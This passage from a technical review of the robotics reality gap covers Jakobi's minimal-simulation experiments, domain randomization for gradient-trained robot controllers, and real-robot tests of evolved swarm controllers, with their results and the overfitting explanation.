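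The simulated junction had a continuous wall behind the robot, where the real one had the corridor the robot had just left. Jakobi treated this stretch of wall as an implementation aspect, so it produced maximum sensor readings in some trials, low readings in others, and random readings in others. A controller that used those readings to choose its turn could not score reliably.

The program also drew new values for these features at the start of each trial:

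| Feature | Range | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Side of the light | Left or right | Implementation aspect |
| Corridor width | 13 to 23 cm | Implementation aspect |
| Length of first corridor | 40 to 60 cm | Implementation aspect |
| Length of lit section | 2 to 12 cm | Implementation aspect |
| Starting direction | Up to 22.5 degrees off straight ahead | Implementation aspect |
| Error in wheel speeds | Up to 1 cm per second either way | Base set |
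| Distance below which a sensor gives its maximum reading | 4.1 to 6.1 cm | Base set |
| Distance above which a sensor reads zero | 7.1 to 10.1 cm | Base set |

The error in wheel speeds made the simulated robot curve when it should have gone straight, by a different amount in each trial. The sensor model was also rough. Real infrared sensors respond to objects across a wide arc, so they can detect a wall closer than the point straight ahead. Jakobi allowed for this by replacing the straight-line distance d, in centimetres, with 10 + (d − 10)/3 in the look-up table. He chose the 3 fairly arbitrarily, without accurate measurement.

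A genetic algorithm evolved networks that usually had ten neurons. Each evaluation averaged the scores from ten trials of 15 simulated seconds each. The score for a trial was the distance travelled, plus a bonus of 100 for turning the correct way. Whenever two parents produced offspring, the algorithm evaluated the parents again, which helped remove networks that had only been lucky. Reliable controllers consistently appeared within about 1,000 generations. This took around four hours on a workstation, while the same trials on a real robot would have taken more than 17 months.

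Jakobi then ran one typical network on a real Khepera for 60 consecutive trials, 20 in each of three corridors 11, 18 and 23 centimetres wide. The light was on the left in half the trials and on the right in the rest. The robot succeeded in all 60, including those in the 11-centimetre corridor, which was narrower than any in training.

This is strong evidence that the network worked well in those corridors. If its true success rate had been below 95 per cent, the chance of 60 successes in 60 trials would have been less than one in twenty. But all the trials used the same network, so they can't show how often other runs of evolution would produce one that transfers equally well.

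### Telling triangles from squares

The second experiment used the Sussex gantry robot, a camera that motors move around a 150 by 100 centimetre arena as if it were on wheels. A white triangle and a white square of similar size hung on one black wall, and the robot had to approach the triangle.

Harvey, Husbands and Cliff had already evolved controllers for this task on the real gantry in 1994. That took about 36 hours, and the controllers succeeded roughly 80 per cent of the time, but only under particular lighting. Opening the laboratory blinds could make them fail. When the researchers hung up lamps that flashed at different frequencies, the controllers failed completely.

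The flashing lights would have been difficult to model realistically, so Jakobi modelled only what stayed roughly constant under them. The camera measured brightness on a scale from 0 to 15. Points on either white shape gave 14 or 15, and points on the black walls gave 0 to 13. Points on the floor or ceiling could take any value, and Jakobi deliberately made them useless to the controller.

How the values varied within those ranges was an implementation aspect, and each trial used one of three methods. The values changed randomly over time, changed as the robot turned, or stayed fixed for the whole trial, with all points of the same kind sharing one value. A controller could therefore rely on the shapes being brighter than the wall, but not on any particular pattern of variation.

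The gantry's mirror was slightly warped, its rollers slid instead of rolling, and its motors sometimes jammed. Jakobi varied the base set to cover such faults. In each trial, the program tilted the camera's view by 1 to 8 degrees, moved the corners of the shapes by up to 5 centimetres, and changed how quickly the robot responded to motor commands.

At first Jakobi used the same kind of network and genetic algorithm as the 1994 study, so he could compare the results directly. Repeated runs failed to produce a reliable controller, which he took to mean that the old networks could not handle so much variation. He then obtained reliable controllers with a new kind of network, whose size could also evolve. One took nearly 6,000 generations and about 12 hours of computing.

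On the real gantry, with the disco lights on, this network reached the triangle in 98 of 100 trials when the triangle was on the right and in 97 of 100 when it was on the left. One of the five failures happened while someone was polishing the rails and Jakobi's body briefly blocked the lights. In another, the robot drove into a wall for no obvious reason. In the other three, the robot started from the position farthest from the triangle, turned past the triangle and ran out of time.

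These results are much better than the 80 per cent reported for the earlier controllers, even though the lighting was harder. But Jakobi also changed the network and the genetic algorithm and moved evolution into a simulator, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of varying the trials. The real trials used the same four starting positions as training, so they are weak evidence of how well the controllers would do from other positions.

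### The eight-legged walker

In the March draft, Jakobi noted that nobody had yet tested his hypothesis on robots with complicated movement, such as walking robots. He later reported an experiment in *Running Across the Reality Gap* with an eight-legged robot about 30 centimetres long, with two motors in each leg. The robot had to walk forward, turn away from objects on either side and back away from anything it bumped into.

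An accurate simulator would need to predict what happens when legs collide, pull against each other or fail to hold up the body. Jakobi left these cases out because they don't happen when the robot walks well. His model calculated a speed for each side of the robot by adding up the movements of the four legs on that side, giving more weight to legs closer to the ground. This is physically wrong, since a leg in the air can't push the robot along. But a controller could get the highest speed only by keeping the legs that pushed the right way on the ground and lifting the others high. The fitness function also penalized unstable postures and dragging the belly.

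The simulator had to be accurate only for good walking, because controllers that walked badly would never be transferred to the real robot. Reliable controllers evolved in about 3,500 generations, which took around 14 hours. Jakobi reports that they walked successfully on the real robot and avoided obstacles. He gives no success rates or measurements of the real movement, because the robot had no sensors to record it. Controllers also worked on the real robot when a programming error had applied the penalty for instability more or less at random.

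This experiment supports the idea of a minimal simulation but provides little evidence about trial-to-trial variation. Jakobi added no variation to make the controllers robust or have them ignore implementation aspects. He judged the model accurate enough for successful walking and thought it too simple to contain anything misleading that a controller could use. He did randomize the order of the four test situations, but this was to ensure that the robot could handle each one whatever came before it.

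### How far the hypothesis holds

Jakobi's three experiments show that crude simulators can produce controllers that work on real robots. They don't measure what the variation contributed, because none of them compared controllers evolved with and without variation in the same simulator. Smith (1998) comes closer to measuring this in *Blurred Vision*. He evolved controllers for a robot with a camera that had to find a tennis ball and push it toward a goal, and got good controllers that behaved the same way in simulation and in reality only after making the simulator sufficiently unreliable.

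The method also depends on the designer noticing what needs to vary. Jakobi considers this the hardest part of making implementation aspects unreliable, because many of them are accidental by-products of the program. For example, the light sensors that Meeden measured were correlated. If a designer varied only the amount of noise between trials, the simulated noise would still be independent between sensors in every trial, and a controller could rely on that independence.

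Too much variation can prevent evolution from finding any reliable controller, as happened with the original networks on the gantry task. The designer then has to improve the model so it needs less variation, or use a more capable network or search method. With too little variation, evolution may find controllers easily, but they are less likely to transfer. Jakobi suggests setting the range of variation from the designer's estimate of how inaccurate the model is, so an overconfident designer will probably make it too narrow.

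These conditions make the hypothesis hard to refute. It concerns only reliable controllers, so it predicts nothing if none evolve. If a reliable controller fails on the robot, the designer can say that some aspect of the simulation varied too little. Jakobi accepts part of this objection and presents the hypothesis as a method to judge by its usefulness, not as a single claim that an experiment could prove true or false. A sharper test would be to fix the ranges of variation in advance, measure whether the real robot lies within them, and count how many evolved controllers fail.

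Even if the designer finds every relevant aspect, the argument doesn't cover differences outside the ranges used in training. In the T-maze simulator, infrared sensors gave their maximum reading up to a distance that varied between 4.1 and 6.1 centimetres. If the real sensors had done so up to 8 centimetres, training would not have selected for controllers that could cope. The success in the 11-centimetre corridor shows that a controller can work beyond its training range, but this doesn't follow from Jakobi's argument. A controller may also fail inside the ranges, because each evaluation samples only a few of the possible combinations.

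Jakobi argues that the method can scale to harder tasks because the difficulty of building a minimal simulation depends on the complexity of the base set, and not directly on that of the robot or its behaviour. A long maze with a series of lights to remember would be much harder to solve than the T-maze, but would need almost the same simulator. This argument helps less when the task depends on complicated physics. Turning an object between the fingers of a robot hand, for example, depends on the details of contact and friction, so the base set would have to include them.

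Better simulators have not solved the problem either. In *20 Years of Reality Gap*, Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis (2017) report that they tried several physics engines for evolving robot controllers and found a reality gap with all of them. They doubt that any simulator will be both fast enough for evolution and accurate enough to make transfer easy. One of their proposals is to detect unreliable behaviour by simulating the same controller many times with random variation, in friction for example, and measuring the average and spread of its scores. A large spread would suggest that the behaviour may not transfer, though a small one would be reassuring only about the properties that the researchers had varied.

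## Domain randomization and how gradient-trained robots transfer

Jakobi varied his simulators from trial to trial to stop evolved controllers from depending on the simulators' errors. Twenty years later, researchers training robots with gradients were using the same idea on a much larger scale, under the name domain randomization. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, explain the hope behind it, which is that a network trained in enough different simulators may treat the real world as one more of them.

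### One objective, several optimizers

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, state the objective as an average over simulators. In the earlier notation, where J(θ, ξ) is the expected return of weights θ in a world with physical properties ξ, training looks for the weights that achieve

max over θ of E[J(θ, ξ)]

where each trial draws a new ξ from a distribution that the designer chooses.

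Jakobi's genetic algorithm was already maximizing an estimate of this quantity in the T-maze, where fitness was the average score over ten varied trials. A genetic algorithm uses the averages to rank networks, while PPO uses returns from the same kind of trials to estimate which way to change a network's weights.

The earlier example of a shortcut shows that the pressure on the controller is the same. There the shortcut averaged p, the fraction of trials that contained the artefact, and the honest strategy averaged 0.8. Suppose a controller takes the shortcut with probability q. Its expected return is

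q · p + (1 − q) · 0.8

and the slope of this with respect to q is p − 0.8. If the artefact is present in fewer than 80 per cent of trials, the slope is negative, and gradient ascent makes the shortcut rarer. A GA with enough trials per network turns against the shortcut at exactly the same point.

Planning methods can also use this objective. Peng and colleagues describe earlier work by Mordatch and co-workers, who searched for movements that succeeded across a set of simulated dynamics and then ran them on Darwin, a small humanoid robot.

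Luck matters more in a GA, where a network can survive because its few trials happened to be easy. A gradient method can pool trials from many simulators into each update to a single network, so any one lucky trial has less effect.

### What varies, and how far

Jakobi advised varying the modelled interactions slightly and everything else so much that no controller could rely on it. Work on domain randomization includes both kinds of variation, though researchers seldom describe them that way. Tobin and colleagues gave every object in their simulated scenes a random colour, gradient or checker pattern, including the object the network had to find, so the network could not use colour to find it.

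Simulators usually vary physical properties around a measured or default value. Peng and colleagues trained a robot arm to push a puck across a table in a simulator that randomized 95 parameters. The mass of each arm segment ranged from a quarter of its default value to four times that value, and the damping of each joint from a fifth to twenty times. The simulated puck weighed between 0.1 and 0.4 kilograms, while the real one weighed about 0.2.

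Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, used narrower ranges to train a robot hand at OpenAI. They varied surface friction by up to 30 per cent either way, masses by up to 50 per cent and the size of the object by up to 5 per cent. They also simulated effects that the physics engine lacked, such as slack in the motors, delayed commands and tracking markers that briefly disappeared. They left out the hand's touch sensors because the readings depended on air pressure and temperature in ways that would have been hard to model.

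*Physical AI* recommends redrawing each property as often as it changes in reality, so an object's mass should stay fixed throughout a trial while sensor noise changes with every reading. Andrychowicz and colleagues added two kinds of error to the position readings, one fixed for the whole trial and one that changed at every step.

Choosing all these ranges by hand is slow. For a later version of the hand, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, introduced automatic domain randomization, which widens the ranges during training. It starts with a single simulator calibrated to the real hand, so every range has zero width. The procedure then repeats these steps:

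1. Pick one property and set it to the upper or lower end of its current range. Draw the other properties at random.
2. Run the controller in that simulator and record its performance.
3. After enough runs at that end of the range, average the results. If the average is above an upper threshold, move the end outward by a fixed step. If it is below a lower threshold, move the end back in.

Between these tests, the controller trains in simulators drawn from the current ranges, so it doesn't face the full variation at the start. This may help with the difficulty that Jakobi's first gantry networks had. But the ranges grow according to what the controller can handle, and the procedure doesn't check whether the real hand's properties fall inside them.

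Other methods use real recordings to set the ranges. *Physical AI* describes one from 2019, SimOpt, which adjusts the distribution until simulated runs of the current controller resemble real ones, then retrains the controller and repeats. This corrects for a designer's overconfidence about the ranges, but it makes training depend on data from the robot.

Akkaya and colleagues point out that automatic domain randomization works with any training algorithm. They used it with PPO for the controller and supervised learning for the vision network, and an evolutionary algorithm could use it too. Fast parallel simulation is not limited to gradient training either, because evolution strategies can also spread their trials over many simulators. *Physical AI* reports that Isaac Gym, a 2021 simulator that keeps the physics and the training on one graphics processor, ran 100 to 1,000 times faster than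 systems that simulated on ordinary processors.

### The record before 2025

In one of the earliest applications, described by Tobin and colleagues, Sadeghi and Levine trained a network to steer a small drone from camera images, using varied simulated scenes and about 200 textures. The real drone then avoided collisions in hallways and open spaces, a task that does not require much precision.

Tobin and colleagues tested whether randomization could support more precise work. Their network estimated the position of an object on a table from one camera image. Trained only on crude simulated images, it was accurate to about 1.5 centimetres on real ones, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres in simulation. A robot using these estimates picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. However, standard planning software moved the arm, so this is evidence about the transfer of vision, not of learned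 control.

Peng and colleagues transferred a learned controller to a real robot arm, which had to push a puck to within 7 centimetres of a random target. They trained the controller in simulation with a gradient method called recurrent deterministic policy gradient. Training used about 100 million time steps and took about eight hours on 100 processor cores. They did little to match the simulator to the real arm, and the simulated and real arms moved quite differently when given the same commands.

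| Network | Trained with randomization? | Success in varied simulators | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | No | 51% | 0% | 10 |
| No memory | Yes | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Last eight states and actions as extra inputs | Yes | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Memory (LSTM) | Yes | 91% | 89% | 28 |

The first two rows best show the effect of varying the simulator during training, because neither controller had memory. The success rate on the real arm rose from 0 in 10 to 8 in 12, which is very unlikely to be chance. The further rise with memory is less certain because it rests on few trials.

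Peng and colleagues also trained controllers with memory with one source of variation removed at a time. Success on the real robot fell from 89 per cent to 64 per cent with fixed arm masses, 48 per cent with fixed puck friction, 29 per cent with fixed timing between actions and 25 per cent without sensor noise. Variation in timing and sensor noise therefore mattered more here than variation in mass and friction.

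Andrychowicz and colleagues tackled a harder problem, in which a five-fingered hand had to turn a block to one target orientation after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, took more than 80 seconds over one target or completed 50 rotations. They trained the controllers with PPO and tested five of them on the real hand for ten trials each, interleaving the trials in case the hand's condition changed.

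| Training simulator | Median rotations on the real hand | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| All randomizations | 13 | 18.8 |
| No sensor noise | 8.5 | 15.1 |
| No variation in physical properties | 2 | 3.5 |
| No added effects such as delays and motor slack | 2 | 3.5 |
| No randomization | 0 | 1.1 |

Each row represents a single trained controller, so the smaller differences could come from the random seed. The first row differs much more from the last three. Sensor noise seemed to matter little because the motion-tracking system was very accurate. When cameras estimated the block's position instead, training without sensor noise reduced the median from 11.5 to 3.5.

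Even the best of these controllers, the fully randomized one, did much worse on the real hand, with a median of 13 rotations against 50 in simulation. Trials stopped at 50, so the true difference may be larger. Locking one wrist joint raised the real median to 28.5. A network without memory, trained with PPO in the same randomized simulators, had a median of only 3.5, perhaps because it could not work out the properties of the hand and block during a trial.

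Akkaya and colleagues then trained the hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube. A conventional program worked out which faces to turn, and the learned controller turned them. *Physical AI* reports that in ten trials on the real hand, the controller completed 6 of the 10 when the solution needed 15 face rotations, and 2 of the 10 when it needed 26, the hardest case. Sensors built into the cube supplied some of the information in these trials.

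Aljalbout and colleagues credit domain randomization with helping a four-legged robot move with agility in 2018 and a drone controller outperform human racing champions in 2023. They also say that system identification, which fits the simulator to measurements of the real robot, is crucial in both locomotion and flight. These successes show what the two methods can do together, but not how much randomization contributed.

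### What randomization costs

Training takes longer when the simulator keeps changing. Andrychowicz and colleagues needed about 3 years of simulated experience to teach the hand to turn the block in an unchanging simulator, and about 100 years to reach the same performance with full randomization. On their cluster of 6,144 processor cores, training took an hour and a half without randomization and 50 hours with it.

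Wide ranges can also make a controller too cautious. Suppose a robot earns a reward equal to its speed, but falls and earns nothing if its speed exceeds the floor's grip limit. The real limit is 1, and if the simulator uses exactly this limit, the best speed is 1. If the simulated limit instead varies evenly between 0.8 and 1.2, and the robot cannot sense it, the best speed is 0.8. The real robot then earns a fifth less than it could, because it was trained to avoid falling on slipperier floors that it will never encounter.

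Widening the range further does not necessarily make the robot safer. With limits between 0.5 and 1.5, a speed v succeeds in a fraction 1.5 − v of simulators, so the expected reward is v(1.5 − v). This is highest at v = 0.75, where the robot falls in a quarter of the simulators. Because the objective is the average reward, the gain from extra speed on good floors outweighs the loss from falls on the worst ones. Jakobi wanted controllers that did well in every trial, but maximizing an average does not guarantee this, whether by evolution or gradients. *Physical AI* therefore recommends reporting results for separate groups of conditions as well as the overall average.

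In the same example, the robot trained on limits of 0.8 to 1.2 would fall every time on a floor with a limit of 0.7, which is outside that range. Tobin and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained their vision network with only the target object on the table. Its average error on real images was 1.5 centimetres when the target was alone, but 7.2 centimetres when other objects were present. Training with other objects on the table reduced the error in those cluttered scenes to 1.8 centimetres.

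The robot hand had comparable trouble with a ball, which it could turn only a few times in a row. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest this may be because they had not randomized any of the simulator's settings for rolling, or because a ball may be more sensitive to details the simulator left out, such as screw holes in the hand. They did not test which was right.

### Zero-shot results in 2025 and 2026

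Manipulation is now a harder test of zero-shot transfer than walking. One of the strongest recent results that *Physical AI* describes is GraspVLA, a 2025 model that takes in images and instructions and outputs robot actions. After pretraining on a billion frames of simulated grasping, it grasped real objects with no further training. GraspVLA learned from simulated examples, however, whereas the hand was trained with reinforcement learning.

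Another 2025 study, InternData-A1, compared simulated and real training data more directly. It pretrained a model on 630,000 simulated robot trajectories and no real ones. The model's performance, including on real tasks, matched that of a model with the same architecture trained largely on real data. *Physical AI* notes that such results are strongest where success depends mainly on geometry, as in picking up objects. Where success depends on friction and contact forces, the quality of simulated data is limited by how well the simulator's physics is calibrated.

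In a 2026 system called Agentic RSR, an AI coding agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra built a simulated scene from a video of a robot's workspace and developed a control program by running it there. Of 18 tasks across two robot arms, the program succeeded at 10 in simulation, and 8 of those also worked on the real robots. This is an example of good transfer by a controller that an agent wrote as a program, without evolution or gradient training.

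ASAP, one of the leading 2025 methods for agile humanoid movement, used recordings from a real Unitree G1 robot to correct its simulator and then trained the controller further, rather than relying on zero-shot transfer. It tracked movements more accurately than domain randomization did.

The label "zero-shot" can also hide how much real-world data and testing went into a controller. *Physical AI* points out that developers may have used real data to measure the robot's properties, reconstruct the scene, train the vision system or choose which version of the controller to keep. The 2018 hand's controller never trained on real data, but Akkaya and colleagues acknowledge that its developers had to repeatedly adjust the simulator's randomization and check the results on the real hand.

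These studies show that gradient-trained controllers can transfer well. They provide little evidence about whether evolved controllers would do better or worse, because none of them evolved a controller in the same simulators, and evolution has rarely had comparable resources. The Rubik's cube controller trained on roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience over several months, about 9,000 times as much as the year and a half or so used to evolve Jakobi's T-maze controllers. The tasks also differ so much in difficulty that comparing their success rates would be meaningless.

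### One algorithm and four simulated fish

*Robots that learn to evaluate models of collective behavior* (Hocke, Gerken and colleagues, 2026) allows a cleaner test of how much the simulator matters. The study used a plastic guppy that a small robot under the tank moved with a magnet. The plastic guppy had to lead a live one back and forth between two corners of the one-metre tank. The score was the number of times the live fish reached the current goal in 15 minutes.

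Hocke and colleagues first trained the controller on simulated fish, and tried four models of guppy behaviour. The simplest fish always swam toward the robot at constant speed. The second was repelled by the robot, aligned with it or attracted to it, depending on the distance. In the third, similar influences acted as forces that also changed the fish's speed. The fourth was a neural network trained on recordings of real guppies.

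Hocke and colleagues trained all four controllers with PPO, and they list one group of settings, one reward and one set of inputs and actions. Each controller then did 18 trials with live fish, without further training.

| Simulated fish used in training | Goals per trial in simulation | Goals per trial with live fish | Sim-to-real gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows | 60.4 | 9.8 | 51.3 |
| Distance zones | 40.7 | 5.8 | 34.9 |
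| Social forces | 50.9 | 21.0 | 29.9 |
| Neural network | 11.8 | 12.9 | 7.8 |

The gap in the last column is the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of simulated and real scores. With 18 trials on each side, it can be calculated by sorting each set of scores from lowest to highest, pairing them in order and averaging the absolute differences. The neural-network fish has a gap of 7.8 even though its two averages differ by only 1.1, because live guppies varied much more between trials than simulated ones did.

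The first controller shows how a large gap can arise. Because its simulated fish always followed, it learned to drive to the goal and wait there, ignoring the fish. Many real guppies followed less reliably. This is a simulator artefact like those Jakobi and colleagues found in their Khepera experiments, but in the behaviour of an animal rather than the physics of a robot.

Controllers with smaller gaps did not always perform better. The social-forces controller led live fish to the most goals (378), while the controller with the smallest gap led them to 232. The zones controller had a smaller gap than the one that simply waited, but it reached fewer goals (104 versus 177). Hocke and colleagues were using the gap to judge the models of fish behaviour, so the score with live fish was not their main concern.

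To check that these differences did not come from lucky training runs, Hocke and colleagues trained five more controllers on each fish model with new random seeds. In simulation, the variance in average score between fish models was about 134 times the variance between controllers trained on the same model. Only one controller per model was tested with live fish, so the real-world evidence comes from four controllers. Even so, the differences are far larger than we would expect from changing the seed alone.

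With the algorithm fixed, changing the simulated fish changed the gap more than sixfold, so the experiment isolates much of the simulator's contribution. A study that trained an evolved controller in one simulator and a PPO controller in another could find a difference this large even if the two algorithms were equally good. The experiment did not test evolution with these four fish, but an evolutionary algorithm would probably also have found the strategy of waiting at the goal, because waiting there required no precise movements and scored very well with the fish that always followed.

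## Real-robot tests of evolved robot swarms

Some of the most systematic tests of evolved controllers on real robots come from swarm robotics. A robot swarm is a group of simple robots that each run a copy of the same controller, with no leader and only local sensing. Designers can usually say what the group should achieve, but working out what each robot should do to achieve it is hard. Evolution avoids this problem because it scores the whole group's behaviour.

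Birattari, Ligot and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Off-Line Design of Robot Swarms*, argue that most earlier studies were a poor test of how well off-line design works. The studies typically covered a single mission, and many tested the result only in simulation. Researchers often watched the evolved behaviour, adjusted the algorithm or the fitness function, and tried again until they were satisfied. Birattari and colleagues propose testing each method on several missions without any adjustment, comparing it with other methods under equal conditions, and using real robots. In their example, a gardener's computers design a controller for her robots while she drives to each customer. She has no time to test the controller before using it, so it has to transfer zero-shot, without the repeated checks on the real robot that OpenAI's hand needed in 2018.

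### Nine evolutionary methods and five missions

Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods*, carried out a test of this kind. They used 20 e-pucks, two-wheeled robots 7 centimetres across that can sense obstacles, light, the shade of the floor and nearby robots. The swarm had to perform five missions in a walled arena of 4.91 square metres:

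| Mission | Task | Score | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR-aggregation | Gather on either of two black areas | Robots on the more crowded area, summed over time | 180 s |
| Homing | Gather on one black area | Robots there at the end | 120 s |
| Foraging | Go back and forth between food sources and a nest | Number of round trips | 180 s |
| Shelter | Gather in an area with walls on three sides | Robots inside, summed over time | 180 s |
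| Directional gate | Pass through a gate from north to south | Correct crossings minus wrong ones | 120 s |

Nine of the methods evolved neural networks. The simplest, EvoStick, is a genetic algorithm that keeps the best 20 of 100 networks in each generation and replaces the other 80 with mutated copies of them. Two methods used CMA-ES, and two used xNES, a closely related evolution strategy. The other four were versions of NEAT, which evolves the network's connections as well as their weights. Every network had 25 inputs and set the speeds of the robot's two wheels. The smallest fully connected networks had 50 weights, while the versions of CMA-ES and xNES with a hidden layer had about 350.

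For comparison, Hasselmann and colleagues included Chocolate, a method that builds controllers from ready-made parts. These parts are six behaviours (explore, stop, approach light, avoid light, approach other robots and avoid other robots) and six conditions for switching between them, such as a black floor or a certain number of neighbours. A robot performs one behaviour at a time and may switch to another when a condition is met. A simple controller for homing could make the robot explore until the floor is black and then stop.

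Chocolate belongs to AutoMoDe, a family of methods that Francesca and colleagues (2014) introduced to make automatic design more robust to the reality gap. It builds controllers from parts that researchers wrote by hand, once, without any particular mission in mind. For each mission, a search algorithm chooses which parts to use, how to connect them and what settings to give them. A controller can have at most four behaviours.

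The study also included RandomWalk, an untrained controller that any successful design method should outperform. With RandomWalk, the robot drives straight until it meets an obstacle, turns for a random time and drives on.

Chocolate and the nine evolutionary methods used the same simulator and could each run 200,000 simulated trials per design. Each method produced ten controllers for every mission, making 500 in all. Hasselmann and colleagues added noise to the simulated sensors and wheels and varied the robots' starting positions. They kept the amount of noise the same in every trial, whereas Jakobi recommended varying it.

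### What happened on the real robots

In simulation, the evolved networks generally did about as well as Chocolate's controllers, and sometimes better, and all the methods clearly beat RandomWalk. On the real robots, every evolutionary method did significantly worse than Chocolate and only marginally better than RandomWalk. Chocolate's scores also fell, but by much less, and RandomWalk's hardly changed.

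The few differences among the nine evolutionary methods in simulation disappeared on the robots, so choosing a method by its simulated score would not have improved the results. The much more sophisticated CMA-ES, xNES and NEAT had no practical advantage over EvoStick.

Ligot and Birattari (2022), in *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, measured how misleading simulated scores can be. They collected 1,021 controllers from seven earlier studies, including this one, all with real scores from e-puck swarms. For each controller, they calculated

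error = ((simulated score − real score) / real score)²

The median squared relative error was about 0.1 for controllers built from ready-made parts, so their simulated scores were typically off by about a third of the real score. For evolved networks, the median was almost 26, which corresponds to a gap of about five times the real score. A typical evolved network therefore scored about six times as much in simulation as on the robots.

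The videos and tracking data of Hasselmann and colleagues suggest two physical causes. First, simulated robots slid past each other and along the walls, while real ones tended to get stuck and form clusters, mostly against the walls. The Habitat navigation simulator has a similar sliding error. Second, simulated robots moved in orderly circles, but real e-pucks differ slightly from one another, and some of their paths were squashed and irregular. Both problems were worse where the robots were crowded together.

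Hasselmann and colleagues nonetheless consider the simulator reasonably accurate, because RandomWalk behaved almost identically in simulation and reality. However, this is weak evidence that the simulator was accurate in the situations where the evolved swarms had problems. A robot running RandomWalk turns away from every obstacle, so it spends little time pressed against walls or other robots, where the simulator was least accurate. RandomWalk's score was also low from the start, so it had less room to drop.

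### The overfitting explanation

Hasselmann and colleagues explain the results as a form of overfitting, a problem known from statistics. If ten noisy measurements lie roughly along a straight line, a curve with ten adjustable parameters can pass through all of them exactly, but it will probably predict an eleventh badly because it has fitted the noise. A straight line predicts the eleventh better, even though it misses most of the first ten.

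In robot design, the simulator's errors are equivalent to noise in training data. The more behaviours a search can produce, the more likely it is to find one that closely fits those errors.

In the earlier example, every controller would score 50 on the robot. If the simulator's errors now shift each score by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 10, the best of 10 controllers will score about 65 in simulation on average, and the best of 1,000 will score about 82. Both will still score 50 on the robot, so the drop in performance is about twice as large after the wider search.

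The wider search makes the robot perform worse only if it also finds behaviours that score better in simulation but work worse in reality. For example, a plain strategy might score 65 in simulation and 60 on the robot, while one that relies on sliding along walls might score 90 in simulation but 20 on the robot. A method that can produce both will choose wall-sliding because it scores higher in simulation. If a method's ready-made parts can't be combined into that strategy, it will choose the plain one, and the real robot will perform better. Chocolate's designers accepted that their method might miss the best possible controller in order to get this protection.

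The explanation fits much of the evidence. RandomWalk, which was not optimized, had almost no performance gap, and Chocolate, with its restricted choices, had a fairly small one. Among the neural-network controllers, changing the evolutionary algorithm made little difference. If the explanation is right, stopping evolution early should also help, because evolution would have less time to fit the simulator's errors. Hasselmann and colleagues cite earlier results suggesting that it can, though there is no reliable method yet for deciding when to stop.

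The results for different network sizes fit the overfitting explanation less well. Networks with a hidden layer had about seven times as many weights as the simplest ones, so they should have been more prone to overfitting, yet they did not do noticeably worse on the robots. Perhaps 50 weights are already enough to fit the simulator's errors, or the real scores were too close to RandomWalk's to show much difference.

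Ligot and Birattari's collection includes human-designed controllers, some by experts who could program the robots however they liked. The human-designed group had a median error of only 0.08. This suggests that a wide choice of behaviours may do little harm unless an algorithm also searches it intensively for high simulated scores. The evidence is limited because the group also includes RandomWalk and controllers by experts who had to use AutoMoDe's ready-made parts.

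### Replacing reality with a second simulator

A drop in performance on real robots is often attributed to reality being more complex than simulation. In *On Mimicking the Effects of the Reality Gap with Simulation-Only Experiments*, Ligot and Birattari (2018) tested whether the drop requires this extra complexity. They designed controllers in one simulator and scored them in another, which they call a pseudo-reality because it stands in for the real world.

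The two simulators differed only in the amount of noise:

| Source of noise | A | B | Range in a later experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel speed | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 to 0.20 |
| Obstacle sensors | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 to 0.10 |
| Light sensors | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0 to 1.50 |
| Floor sensors | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 to 0.10 |
| Chance of failing to locate a neighbour | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.70 to 1.00 |

In an experiment by Francesca and colleagues, EvoStick beat Vanilla, an earlier version of Chocolate, in simulation but lost to it on e-pucks. Ligot and Birattari chose B by trial and error to reproduce this reversal, and it appeared when controllers designed in A ran in B. B contains no physical effects that A lacks, so the reversal doesn't require a more complex environment.

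B could still be harder, because light readings run from 0 to 1 and an error of up to 0.90 in either direction hides most of the information in them. That could lower every method's score, but it would not by itself explain why the order reversed, so the controllers must also have differed in how much they depended on the conditions in A.

Choosing B to produce the desired result was an obvious weakness. Ligot and Birattari therefore drew many simulators at random from the ranges in the last column, some less noisy than A in certain respects (*Simulation-only experiments to mimic the effects of the reality gap*). The results were much the same, so they did not depend on the particular choice of B, but most of these simulators still had much noisier light sensors than A.

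In 2022, Ligot and Birattari tested whether simulator B could predict real-robot results that had not been used to choose it. For 43,520 pairs of controllers, they checked how often each simulator correctly predicted which controller did better on the robots. Simulator A, in which the controllers had been designed, was right 47 per cent of the time, no better than chance, and B was right 54 per cent of the time. When the two controllers were of different kinds, such as an evolved network and one built from ready-made parts, A was right 51 per cent of the time and B 67 per cent.

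If B predicts reality better, it might seem to be the better simulator for training. Ligot and Birattari tested this by using Chocolate and EvoStick to design controllers in each simulator, for foraging and XOR-aggregation. They ran all 80 controllers on a swarm of 20 e-pucks and measured how much of its simulated score each one lost:

| Method | Designed in | Average loss on the robots | 95% confidence interval |
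|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | A | 29% | 20–38% |
| Chocolate | B | 25% | 13–37% |
| EvoStick | A | 81% | 74–88% |
| EvoStick | B | 86% | 80–92% |

Designing controllers in B did not improve either method's scores on real robots. B seems to have predicted real performance better because the controllers had not been trained in it. When evolution selects controllers in B, they can come to depend on B's errors too.

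This is good evidence that swapping one fixed simulator for another does not solve the problem. But the experiment did not vary the simulator during training, as Jakobi and the domain-randomization researchers recommend. An evolved network that had to score well across the whole range of noise levels might have lost much less than 81 per cent. Ligot and Birattari had also already used both missions when choosing B.

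### Is evolution to blame?

Hasselmann and colleagues trained no networks with gradients, so we can't tell from their experiments whether PPO would have produced controllers that transfer better than the evolved ones. If the problem is that the networks have a wide choice of behaviours, a PPO network with the same inputs and outputs, trained in the same simulator, should also overfit. PPO's random actions might discourage some fragile strategies, but the evolved networks were trained with noise in their wheels and still transferred badly.

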